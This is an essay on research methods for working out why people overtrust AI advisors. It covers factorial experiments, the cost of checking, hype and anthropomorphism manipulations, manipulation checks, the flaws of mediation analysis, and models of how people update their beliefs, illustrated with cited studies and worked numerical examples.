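An experiment that records only whether people accept wrong answers can't show why they accept them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* recommends measuring whether people suspect that an answer may be wrong, whether they check it, and whether they use it. All 18 studies in its summary table examine use, six examine checking, and only two examine suspicion.

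Asking people how likely an answer is to be correct before they decide whether to check it may make them suspicious, so a random half of the participants should do the task without the question. If both groups check equally often, the question probably didn't make people more suspicious.

The number of clicks is a poor measure of how well people check a chatbot's answers. In Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne's experiment with warm and neutral chatbots, 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, yet people who opened more web pages were not more accurate. Some used the chatbot to check its own answers, which Yazan and colleagues count as overreliance. Researchers should therefore record both whether people opened anything and whether they reached a page that could have revealed the error.

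### Varying the cost of checking

Vasconcelos et al. used mazes to control how hard an AI's answer was to check. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI predicted which one was correct. It was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Someone guessing at random among four exits would agree with a wrong answer 25% of the time, compared with 50% for a yes-or-no question, so overreliance is easier to detect.

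The researchers could change the cost in two ways:

- **Size.** The mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. Tracing a path through the largest takes much longer.
- **Explanation.** The AI could highlight its path on the maze, so that a person could quickly see if it went through a wall. It could also write the path as a list of directions, which takes more work to follow.

If people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, a highlighted path should reduce overreliance most in large mazes, where it saves the most effort.

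Changing the maze's size is less useful for separating causes than changing the explanation, because a bigger maze also lowers people's confidence in themselves. Someone who follows the AI through a 50-by-50 maze may do so because checking is tedious or because she thinks the AI is better at hard mazes. Changing the explanation keeps the maze the same, but a highlighted path may look more impressive than a list of directions. Ordinary factual questions allow a simpler test. Everyone sees the same question, answer and link to the source, but the source opens immediately for some people and after 45 seconds for others. The delay slows checking but shouldn't affect what anyone thinks of the answer.

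### Showing the publicity days earlier

Most experiments on hype describe a system to people immediately before they use it. That makes it easy for participants to guess what the researcher expects, and it doesn't show whether the effect lasts. A better test would take place on two occasions:

1. On the first day, in what looks like a survey about advertising, random groups see a real advertisement for a chatbot, an advertisement for something unrelated, or a news report about the chatbot's errors.
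2. About five days later, a seemingly separate study invites the same people to use the chatbot. Before they see any answers, they estimate how many out of 100 will be correct.
3. They then use it on questions with known answers, and the researchers record what they check and accept.

The unrelated advertisement provides the neutral comparison that the German experiments with news articles lacked. Participants should also estimate the accuracy of a rival chatbot that was not in the advertisement. If hype works by raising expectations of a particular product, estimates for the advertised chatbot should rise more than those for its rival. If both rise equally, the advertisement has changed what people think of AI in general.

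The closest existing evidence is a 2024 experiment that Kokje and colleagues describe. Researchers told people different accuracy rates for an AI whose real accuracy stayed the same, and people followed it more when the stated rate was higher. This shows that a claim about accuracy can change how much people rely on an AI. However, a researcher's figure is more credible than an advertisement, and the experiment did not include a delay of several days.

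Even the two-stage test couldn't measure the effect of publicity that people had already seen.

### Where the causes predict opposite results

The most informative experiments make a change that should raise perceived accuracy under one explanation and lower it under another. For example, making a chatbot more humanlike should raise its perceived accuracy if people credit humanlike systems with understanding, but lower it if people think the chatbot is accurate *because* it is a machine.

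If perceived accuracy didn't change, the result would be harder to interpret, because neither cause may be at work or the two may cancel out. To tell which, researchers could measure participants' belief in the machine heuristic a week before the experiment. If the effects cancel out, a humanlike manner should lower perceived accuracy among people who hold the heuristic strongly and raise it among those who don't.

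Most existing experiments are ambiguous in this way. The six-country study found no significant effect of humanlike design on perceived competence. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) gave people advice from a panel of AI advisers and found that a humanlike presentation did not affect reliance, although it made the advice seem more useful in a dating task. The experiment in which a warmer chatbot seemed somewhat more competent suggests that anthropomorphism plays a role, but the warmer chatbot's answers may also have been better.

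Authority needs a different contrast, because people may treat AI as an expert. If an experiment compares an AI with an ordinary person, a preference for the AI could reflect its status as a machine or its apparent expertise. Giving both kinds of adviser either expert or novice standing separates the two. In the pure cases, perceived accuracy might look like this:

| Adviser | If only being a machine matters | If only expertise matters |
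|---|---|---|
| Expert AI | 80% | 80% |
| Novice AI | 80% | 60% |
| Expert human | 60% | 80% |
| Novice human | 60% | 60% |

The expert AI and the novice human each get the same rating in both columns, so an experiment with only those two advisers could not tell the causes apart. The ratings of the novice AI and the expert human can.

Madhavan (2005), in *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization*, used all four advisers in a simulated airport luggage-screening task and varied their accuracy. People relied more on "novice" machines than on "novice" humans, which authority alone can't explain. But when "expert" machines made errors, people relied on them much less than on "expert" humans. That fits the perfect automation schema, in which high expectations make errors more damaging. People still said they trusted machines more than humans, so a questionnaire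 about trust would have missed the reversal.

### A factorial experiment worked in full

A factorial experiment varies several causes at once and independently. Suppose researchers want to test three of them, using 20 questions about consumer law. They write one answer to each and make six of the 20 wrong, so the true accuracy is 70%. They then vary:

- **Label.** The answers come from "an AI system trained in consumer law" or "an adviser trained in consumer law". Mentioning training in both cases keeps the advisers' standing similar.
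- **Wording.** Each answer opens with "I am certain that" or "I think that".
- **Cost of checking.** The relevant page of the law opens immediately or after 45 seconds.

The experiment has two options for each of three causes, and the researchers randomly assign each participant to one of the eight combinations. Participants first read all 20 answers and estimate how many are correct. They then go back through the answers and decide whether to check each one and whether to accept it. The estimate comes first because, if participants could check answers before giving it, those with quick access to the law would find more errors and lower their estimates as a result.

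Every participant contributes to all three comparisons. To find the main effect of the label, the researchers compare the average of the four AI groups with the average of the four human groups. Wording and cost are balanced across the AI and human groups, so they can't account for the difference.

The number of people needed depends on how much individuals vary and how small an effect the researchers want to detect. If estimates of accuracy have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and the effect is 4 points,

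people needed = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 4² = 784

The 1.96 comes from using a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 comes from choosing 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. That makes 98 people in each of the eight groups, or 784 in total. Three separate experiments, one for each cause, would need 784 people each.

It takes far more people to find out whether one cause changes the effect of another. For example, assured wording might raise perceived accuracy by 6 points for the AI but by only 2 points for the human. The researchers would have to estimate each of these effects from half the sample and subtract one from the other, which adds their errors together. To detect a 4-point difference between two effects, the 4 at the start of the formula becomes 16:

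people needed = 16 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 4² = 3,136

If the difference between the effects is only 2 points, the number rises to 12,544. Many experiments with a few hundred participants therefore have little chance of finding such a difference, and their failure to find one is weak evidence that there is none.

The table shows invented results under two rival causes of overreliance on AI. In the first case, people expect machines to be accurate. In the second, they find checking a nuisance. Confident wording has the same small effect in both.

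| Label | Wording | Checking | Expectation: perceived accuracy | Expectation: answers checked | Cost: perceived accuracy | Cost: answers checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Assured | Quick | 86% | 22% | 74% | 60% |
| AI | Assured | Slow | 86% | 18% | 74% | 20% |
| AI | Hedged | Quick | 82% | 26% | 70% | 64% |
| AI | Hedged | Slow | 82% | 22% | 70% | 24% |
| Human | Assured | Quick | 76% | 42% | 74% | 60% |
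| Human | Assured | Slow | 76% | 38% | 74% | 20% |
| Human | Hedged | Quick | 72% | 46% | 70% | 64% |
| Human | Hedged | Slow | 72% | 42% | 70% | 24% |

If expectation is the cause, perceived accuracy would average 84% under the AI label and 74% under the human label, a main effect of 10 points. Since 70% of the answers are correct, people would overtrust the AI by 14 points and the human by 4. They would also check 22% of the AI's answers and 42% of the human's. Making the law quick to open would raise checking only from 30% to 34%, because people would see little reason to look.

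If people skip checking because it takes too long, the label would change neither perceived accuracy nor how often they check. Perceived accuracy would average 72%, close to the truth, but people would check 62% of answers when checking is quick and 22% when it is slow. When checking is slow, people would expect more than a quarter of the answers to be wrong and still leave most answers unchecked.

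A researcher who looked only at the two AI groups with slow checking would struggle to tell the causes apart, because people check 18% or 22% of answers under one cause and 20% or 24% under the other. A study that recorded only how people with an AI behave in ordinary conditions would have the same problem.

Real results would probably fall between these extremes. If the label raised perceived accuracy by 5 points and quick access raised checking by 20 points, both causes would be contributing. The researchers could then test whether quick access raises checking less under the AI label than under the human label, as it should if some people are so sure of the AI that they won't check even when checking is quick. With a standard deviation of 35 points in the share of answers people check, 784 participants could reveal a main effect of 7 points on checking, but the effect of quick access would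 have to differ by about 14 points between the two labels for the study to detect the difference.

Adding the other four causes would produce 2⁷ = 128 combinations, but a carefully chosen set of 16 is enough to estimate all seven main effects without mixing them up with the combined effects of any two causes. 784 people would still be enough, with 49 in each group. However, this design can't distinguish the combined effects of different pairs. If two causes seemed to reinforce each other, researchers would need another experiment to find out which two.

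## What can go wrong when a result is credited to one cause?

Researchers can run a sound factorial experiment and still credit the wrong cause. Random assignment lets them conclude that a manipulation produced the result, but not which part of the manipulation did. Suppose half the participants use a chatbot called "David" and the other half use the same chatbot, called "bot 156", and David's users think its answers are more accurate. The name may have made the chatbot seem human, but it may also have made people think of a competent man or of a company that makes its products carefully.

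### Manipulations that change more than intended

Researchers can credit an effect to one belief only if the manipulation leaves people's other beliefs unchanged. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, tested whether a simple label does this. They had 3,080 Americans read about a country developing nuclear weapons, and told only some of them it was a democracy. They asked everyone about ten things that the basic version of the text didn't mention, such as the country's wealth, religion and oil reserves. The label changed the answers to all ten. People who read "democracy" were more likely to think the country was rich, mostly Christian and allied with the United States.

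Those were sensible guesses, because real democracies often fit that description. An "expert AI" label can also be informative. If systems sold as experts in tax law usually do better on tax questions than general chatbots, someone who raises her estimate of a system's accuracy from 70% to 80% after reading the label may be using what she knows. Researchers could check this by also telling everyone that the system got 140 of 200 test questions right. If the label then made no difference, it had probably worked by changing how accurate people thought the system was. If people still accepted more answers from the "expert", deference to authority would be a better explanation.

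How the human is described matters as much as how the machine is described. In *Who is the Expert?* (Hou and Jung, 2021), people followed the algorithm more in one experiment and the human more in another, although the experiments differed only in how they described the two advisers. Hou and Jung also compared earlier studies. The human was often a physician or another expert in studies where people preferred the human, and usually another participant in studies where they preferred the algorithm. In one study by Bigman and Gray, people preferred a computer with a 95% success rate to a doctor with a 75% success rate, which is weak evidence of what they think of machines in general.

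Dafoe and colleagues tried three ways of keeping people's other beliefs fixed. Asking people to think about the situation in general terms didn't help. Stating more facts about the country worked mainly for beliefs about those facts and closely related ones. The best method was a story in which chance decided whether the country was a democracy. A gunman shot the president, and either the president died and the army took over, or the president survived and the country stayed a democracy.

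The equivalent for a chatbot would be to tell participants that the company drew lots to decide which customers got the version called David, and that every version uses the same model. Participants would then have no reason to think David was a better product. But the explanation would also imply that David is no more accurate than the other versions, which could suppress the effect being studied. It would be safer to give the explanation to only half of the participants and compare the results.

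### What manipulation checks can show

A manipulation check is a question that tests whether a manipulation had its intended effect, such as "How human did the chatbot seem?" It is most useful alongside questions about beliefs that the manipulation should not have changed. The six-country study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues included both kinds of question, so it could show that its humanlike chatbots seemed more human but not more competent. These questions can rule out only the side effects that researchers thought to ask about.

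Questions that check whether a manipulation worked can also change the result. *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* (Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez, 2018) describes research on fluency in which the effects appeared only if people had first rated how easy the task was. In another study, sadness made people less satisfied with their lives, but not if they had first described their feelings. Of 204 psychology articles with a manipulation check, 180 used a verbal question that always came at the same point, so the researchers couldn't tell whether its position affected the results. Testing the manipulation beforehand on different people avoids the problem.

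Some researchers drop everyone who fails a check, but people can fail by misreading the question or pass by guessing. In *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, Nakamura and Imai (2026) reanalyzed an experiment that gave people tips for spotting false news, followed by three questions about the tips. About 82% of people passed each question, but only 66% passed all three. Nakamura and Imai estimate that more than 66% had taken in the tips.

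Careless mistakes could produce such a gap. Suppose 80% of participants take in a label and have a 95% chance of passing each check, while everyone else has a 30% chance. Then 82% will pass each check, but only about 69% will pass all three. Nakamura and Imai show that three checks are enough to work out the true share of participants who took in the label, as long as mistakes on one check are unrelated to mistakes on the others. To estimate the effect on people who took in the manipulation, they also assume that it had no average effect on those who didn't.

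*Making inferential leaps* argues that manipulation checks are at best uninformative, which seems too strong. If a new avatar hardly changes how human a chatbot seems, a check can reveal this, and researchers will know not to treat the lack of an effect on trust as evidence against anthropomorphism.

### Why mediation analysis misleads

Mediation analysis is meant to explain why a manipulation worked by splitting its effect into an indirect part, which passes through some intermediate belief, and a direct part, which doesn't. The usual version can indicate an indirect effect where none exists, even in a randomized experiment.

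Suppose a cue, such as a friendly tone, raises a chatbot's perceived humanness by 0.5 points. People also differ in how much they like technology, and those who like it more rate any chatbot as both more human and more accurate:

perceived humanness = 0.5 × cue + liking for technology + noise

perceived accuracy = liking for technology + other noise

The cue is 1 for people who see it and 0 for everyone else. Liking for technology has a variance of 1, as does the noise in humanness, and the noise terms are unrelated to everything else. Humanness doesn't appear in the second equation, so making the chatbot seem more human has no effect on perceived accuracy. The analysis nevertheless goes like this:

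1. The cue raises humanness by 0.5.
2. Among people with the same cue, each extra point of humanness goes with 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 extra points of perceived accuracy. Half of the variation in humanness comes from liking for technology, which also raises perceived accuracy.
3. The indirect effect is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The true indirect effect is zero. The cue has no effect on perceived accuracy, so the analysis also reports a direct effect of −0.25, which offsets the estimated indirect effect and brings the total to zero. Recruiting more people would make these estimates more precise but would not correct them.

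Randomization doesn't prevent this, because the analysis compares people who gave the same humanness rating. If two people give a rating of 4 and only one of them saw the cue, the other probably likes technology more, since she reached 4 without it. Simonsohn (2022), in *Mediation Analysis is Counterintuitively Invalid*, illustrates the problem with the example of a teacher who gives students weekly quizzes. A student who studies as much without quizzes as others do with them probably loves mathematics, and may do better in the exam for that reason.

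The result looks even more convincing if the cue works in another way. Suppose the friendly tone raises perceived accuracy by 0.25 because it makes the answers clearer. Researchers would again estimate an indirect effect of 0.25, but now with a direct effect of zero. They would wrongly attribute the whole effect to humanness, although it came from clarity.

The financial adviser experiment by Reani and colleagues has this weakness. They concluded from people's humanness ratings that seeming human increases trust, but the eight adviser designs they tested accounted for only 1.6% of the variation in those ratings. They controlled for age, gender, education and income, but not for liking technology. People who rated the adviser as more human also claimed to know more about finance (a correlation of 0.26), so some of them may just have tended to give high ratings.

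### Changing the intermediate belief directly

The remedy is to vary the supposed intermediate belief as well as the original cue. In the invented example, researchers could make the chatbot seem one point more human in a different way, such as by giving it a voice. Perceived accuracy would not change, provided the voice had no other effect on it, whereas the mediation analysis predicts a rise of 0.5.

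Every method of making a chatbot seem human may have side effects, so it helps to use several. *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative* proposes an approach that, as Simonsohn describes it, combines manipulations expected to change the intermediate belief by different amounts. If seeming human makes a chatbot seem more accurate, the manipulations that raise perceived humanness most should also raise perceived accuracy most. Kadambi and colleagues' results don't fit that pattern well, because warmth did more than cognitive empathy to make their chatbot seem human but less to make it seem competent.

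Researchers can also study the two steps in separate experiments, as *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) recommends. One experiment might show that an "expert" label raises the test score people expect from a system by 3 points. In another, researchers might tell people the score and find that each extra point raises the share of answers people accept by 0.5 percentage points. By raising expected accuracy, the label would then increase acceptance by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 percentage points. This assumes that a point of expected accuracy has the same effect whether it comes from a label or a test score.

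Beliefs about accuracy are easier to vary than humanness, because researchers can give people true information. Suppose a chatbot scored 90% on one test and 70% on another, and each participant hears about one of the two. Afterwards, the first group thinks it is right 84% of the time and checks 30% of its answers, while the second group says 74% and checks 36%. Then

change in checking per point of perceived accuracy = (30 − 36) / (84 − 74) = −0.6 points

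This is the number still needed to link hype to checking. The calculation assumes that the information affects checking only by changing perceived accuracy. Hearing any score might remind people to check, so telling both groups a score helps to meet this assumption. *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments* (2023) discusses both this design and one whose control group receives no information.

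The result mostly describes people whose beliefs changed. Someone who stays convinced the chatbot is never wrong, whichever score she hears, contributes nothing to the estimate. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) measures each person's belief just before giving the information. Doing the same here would show how many participants initially believed the chatbot was at or near 100% accurate, and whether they changed their minds.

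### When the AI itself changes

Overtrust can shrink or disappear without anyone changing their mind if the AI becomes more accurate. Suppose people thought in 2023 that a chatbot was right 85% of the time, when it was right on only 70% of their questions. If they still say 85% in 2026 but the chatbot is now right 92% of the time, 15 points of overtrust have become 7 points of undertrust. A survey that asked only what people believed would show no change.

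Researchers can also mistake the effect of improving accuracy for the effect of something else. If perceived accuracy rose over those three years, a researcher might credit advertising, more humanlike design or long experience, when people had noticed that the answers were better. To rule this out, researchers would have to test the chatbot on the same kinds of questions each time they surveyed its users, and record which version people were using.

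Many experiments avoid the problem by simulating an AI with a fixed error rate, but that rate is often far higher than a current system's. This can greatly exaggerate how many mistakes people make in ordinary use. If people follow 60% of wrong answers, they will accept 30 wrong answers in every 100 when half of all answers are wrong, but only about one when 2% are wrong.

It could also underestimate how readily people accept a particular wrong answer, because people may stop looking for errors when errors are rare. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that as AI becomes more capable, its remaining errors become harder to detect because its answers are more convincing. A participant who rejects a crude mistake invented for a study might accept a subtle one from a current model.

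Reusing old answers would help separate changes in people from changes in AI. Each year, researchers could show new participants the same set of 2023 answers, some right and some wrong, without saying when the answers were produced. If people accepted more of the wrong ones each year, the answers could not be the reason, because they would be the same. If people accepted more wrong answers only among those newly produced each year, the more likely explanation would be that the errors had become harder to spot.

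### Who takes part, and for how long

Participants who guess what a study is about may try to give the researchers the result they want. Mummolo and Peterson, in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested this in five political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants in total, telling randomly chosen participants the purpose of the experiment they were in. Knowing the purpose did not change the measured effects. That is reassuring for surveys about opinions, but less so for experiments on whether people check AI output. Someone who realizes that a study is about AI errors may look for them simply because she expects to find some.

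An attention check might itself make people more careful. Hauser and colleagues cite a study in which people answered analytical questions more reflectively after passing a trap question, which tests whether participants read the instructions. An experimenter who puts a trap question just before the AI task may therefore find less overreliance than they would have without it.

Most studies of AI advice last a single session, often with a system the participants have never used. Jones and colleagues found little sign that reliance grew during their experiments. Reliance was usually high from the first trial, at 83% in one experiment. A short session may therefore be a fair way to measure the habits people bring with them, but it can't show what months of use would do.

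Longer studies have found that trust can rise or fall over time. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people who used a chatbot over several sessions saw it as increasingly competent and useful, whichever version they had. Perceived reliability also rose in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a three-wave study. But in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), students' trust in GitHub Copilot, which suggests code, more often rose after they first tried it and fell after extended use. Errors in code are easier to notice, which might explain the difference. Experienced users can also trust a system without thinking it is infallible. According to *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026), Kahr and others found that logistics professionals came to trust an AI over time even though they recognized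 its imperfections.

Results from one country may not hold elsewhere. More than 90% of the people in Reani and colleagues' experiment were from the United States. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' first study, people in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated the same chatbot as more humanlike (3.98 out of 5) than people in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea did (3.29). They may have seen the chatbot differently, or they may have used the scale differently. Running the same randomized experiment in each country and comparing the effects largely avoids the problem with the scale, because the treatment and control groups within a country use it in similar ways.

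### Evidence from ordinary use

Unlike a single survey, a panel survey questions the same people repeatedly, so it can show whether someone starts to see AI as more accurate before or after she stops checking its answers. But the order of events doesn't prove causation. A new job might first expose her to colleagues who praise AI and then leave her with less time to check. People who become disillusioned may also drop out of the panel, which would make trust appear to grow.

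Companies often introduce a new feature to some users before others. Suppose a chatbot adds one-click links to its sources, for users in one region in March and in another in June. Between February and April, the share of answers people check rises from 20% to 32% in the first region and from 20% to 24% in the second. The estimated effect of the links is

(32 − 20) − (24 − 20) = 8 points

Subtracting the second region's increase removes the effect of anything that influenced both regions, such as a widely reported court case. The estimate is wrong if the first region's users would have started checking more anyway, or if they also received a new model in March. Randomly assigning the feature to individual users would solve the first problem, but it would solve the second only if both groups got the new model at the same time.

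A message may have much less effect in the real world than an experiment suggests. Barabas and Jerit (2010), in *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?*, compared three survey experiments on Medicare and immigration with two real government announcements on the same subjects. Giving people information in a survey increased their knowledge and changed their attitudes. The real announcements had a detectable effect only among people who had been exposed to them. An experiment that makes everyone watch a chatbot advertisement would similarly overstate the advertisement's effect on the public, most of whom may never see it.

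Field experiments can test how people use AI when their decisions matter. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes one in selective college admissions. The experiment tests whether different scores from an algorithm lead to different decisions about the same applicant, so the researchers don't need to know which decision is right. A similar experiment could show how much an AI influences professionals, but not whether they follow it too much. Researchers can't deliberately give doctors wrong advice about real patients to find out, but they can vary how advice appears or how quickly its source opens, and later have specialists identify the errors the AI made on its own.

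### Separating prior belief, learning and the threshold for checking

Researchers could also fit a mathematical model to each person's choices. It would estimate three quantities: how often she expects the AI to be wrong before using it (her prior belief), how fast she learns from its answers, and how high her estimate of its error rate has to be before she checks (her threshold). If participants learn after every answer whether it was right, a simple version of the model can use Trattner's rule, rewritten for errors:

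estimated error rate = (κ × starting estimate + number wrong) / (κ + number of answers)

As before, a larger κ gives her starting belief more weight, so she learns more slowly.

A person's first choices don't show whether she skips checking because she expects few errors (her prior) or because she tolerates many (her threshold). Someone who expects 2% of answers to be wrong and checks above 5% won't check, and neither will someone who expects 12% to be wrong and checks above 15%. Only the first comes close to believing that the AI is infallible. Doubling the penalty for a mistake should halve their thresholds, to 2.5% and 7.5%, and only the second person will then check.

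Watching how people react to errors may not separate the effect of learning speed from that of the checking threshold either. Suppose Ann and Ben both start by expecting 2% of answers to be wrong. Ann learns quickly (κ = 10) and checks answers when she expects more than 7% to be wrong, while Ben learns slowly (κ = 50) and checks when he expects more than 3.5% to be wrong. The first answer they see is wrong, and the rest are right.

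| Answers seen so far | Ann's estimated error rate | Ben's estimated error rate | What both do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 2.0% | Don't check |
| 1 wrong | 10.9% | 3.9% | Check |
| 1 wrong, then 6 right | 7.1% | 3.51% | Check |
| 1 wrong, then 7 right | 6.7% | 3.45% | Don't check |

Their choices are identical throughout, so no statistical method could identify the faster learner from these data. Raising the stakes at the start would help distinguish them here too. If the loss from a mistake doubled, Ben's threshold would fall to 1.75%, so he would check the first answer, while Ann's would fall to 3.5%, so she wouldn't.

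Asking for rewarded estimates during the task is more direct, because the estimates would show Ann's belief jumping by almost 9 points after the error and Ben's by about 2. Researchers can also try to change one quantity without changing the others. *Manipulating Prior Beliefs Causally Induces Under- and Overconfidence* did this for people's confidence in themselves, in two experiments with 50 people each. Easier training, or feedback that compared them favorably with others, made people more confident in a later test without improving their performance. A model that included their prior beliefs accounted for the results.

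Real people are less consistent than Ann and Ben, so a realistic model would predict only the probability that someone checks, and would need data on many more choices to do it well. Before running the experiment, researchers should choose priors, learning rates and thresholds, simulate participants who have them, and see whether the model recovers those values. It will fail for anyone who never checks, because their choices would look the same whether they think the AI is always right or have a threshold too high for any of the stakes offered to overcome.
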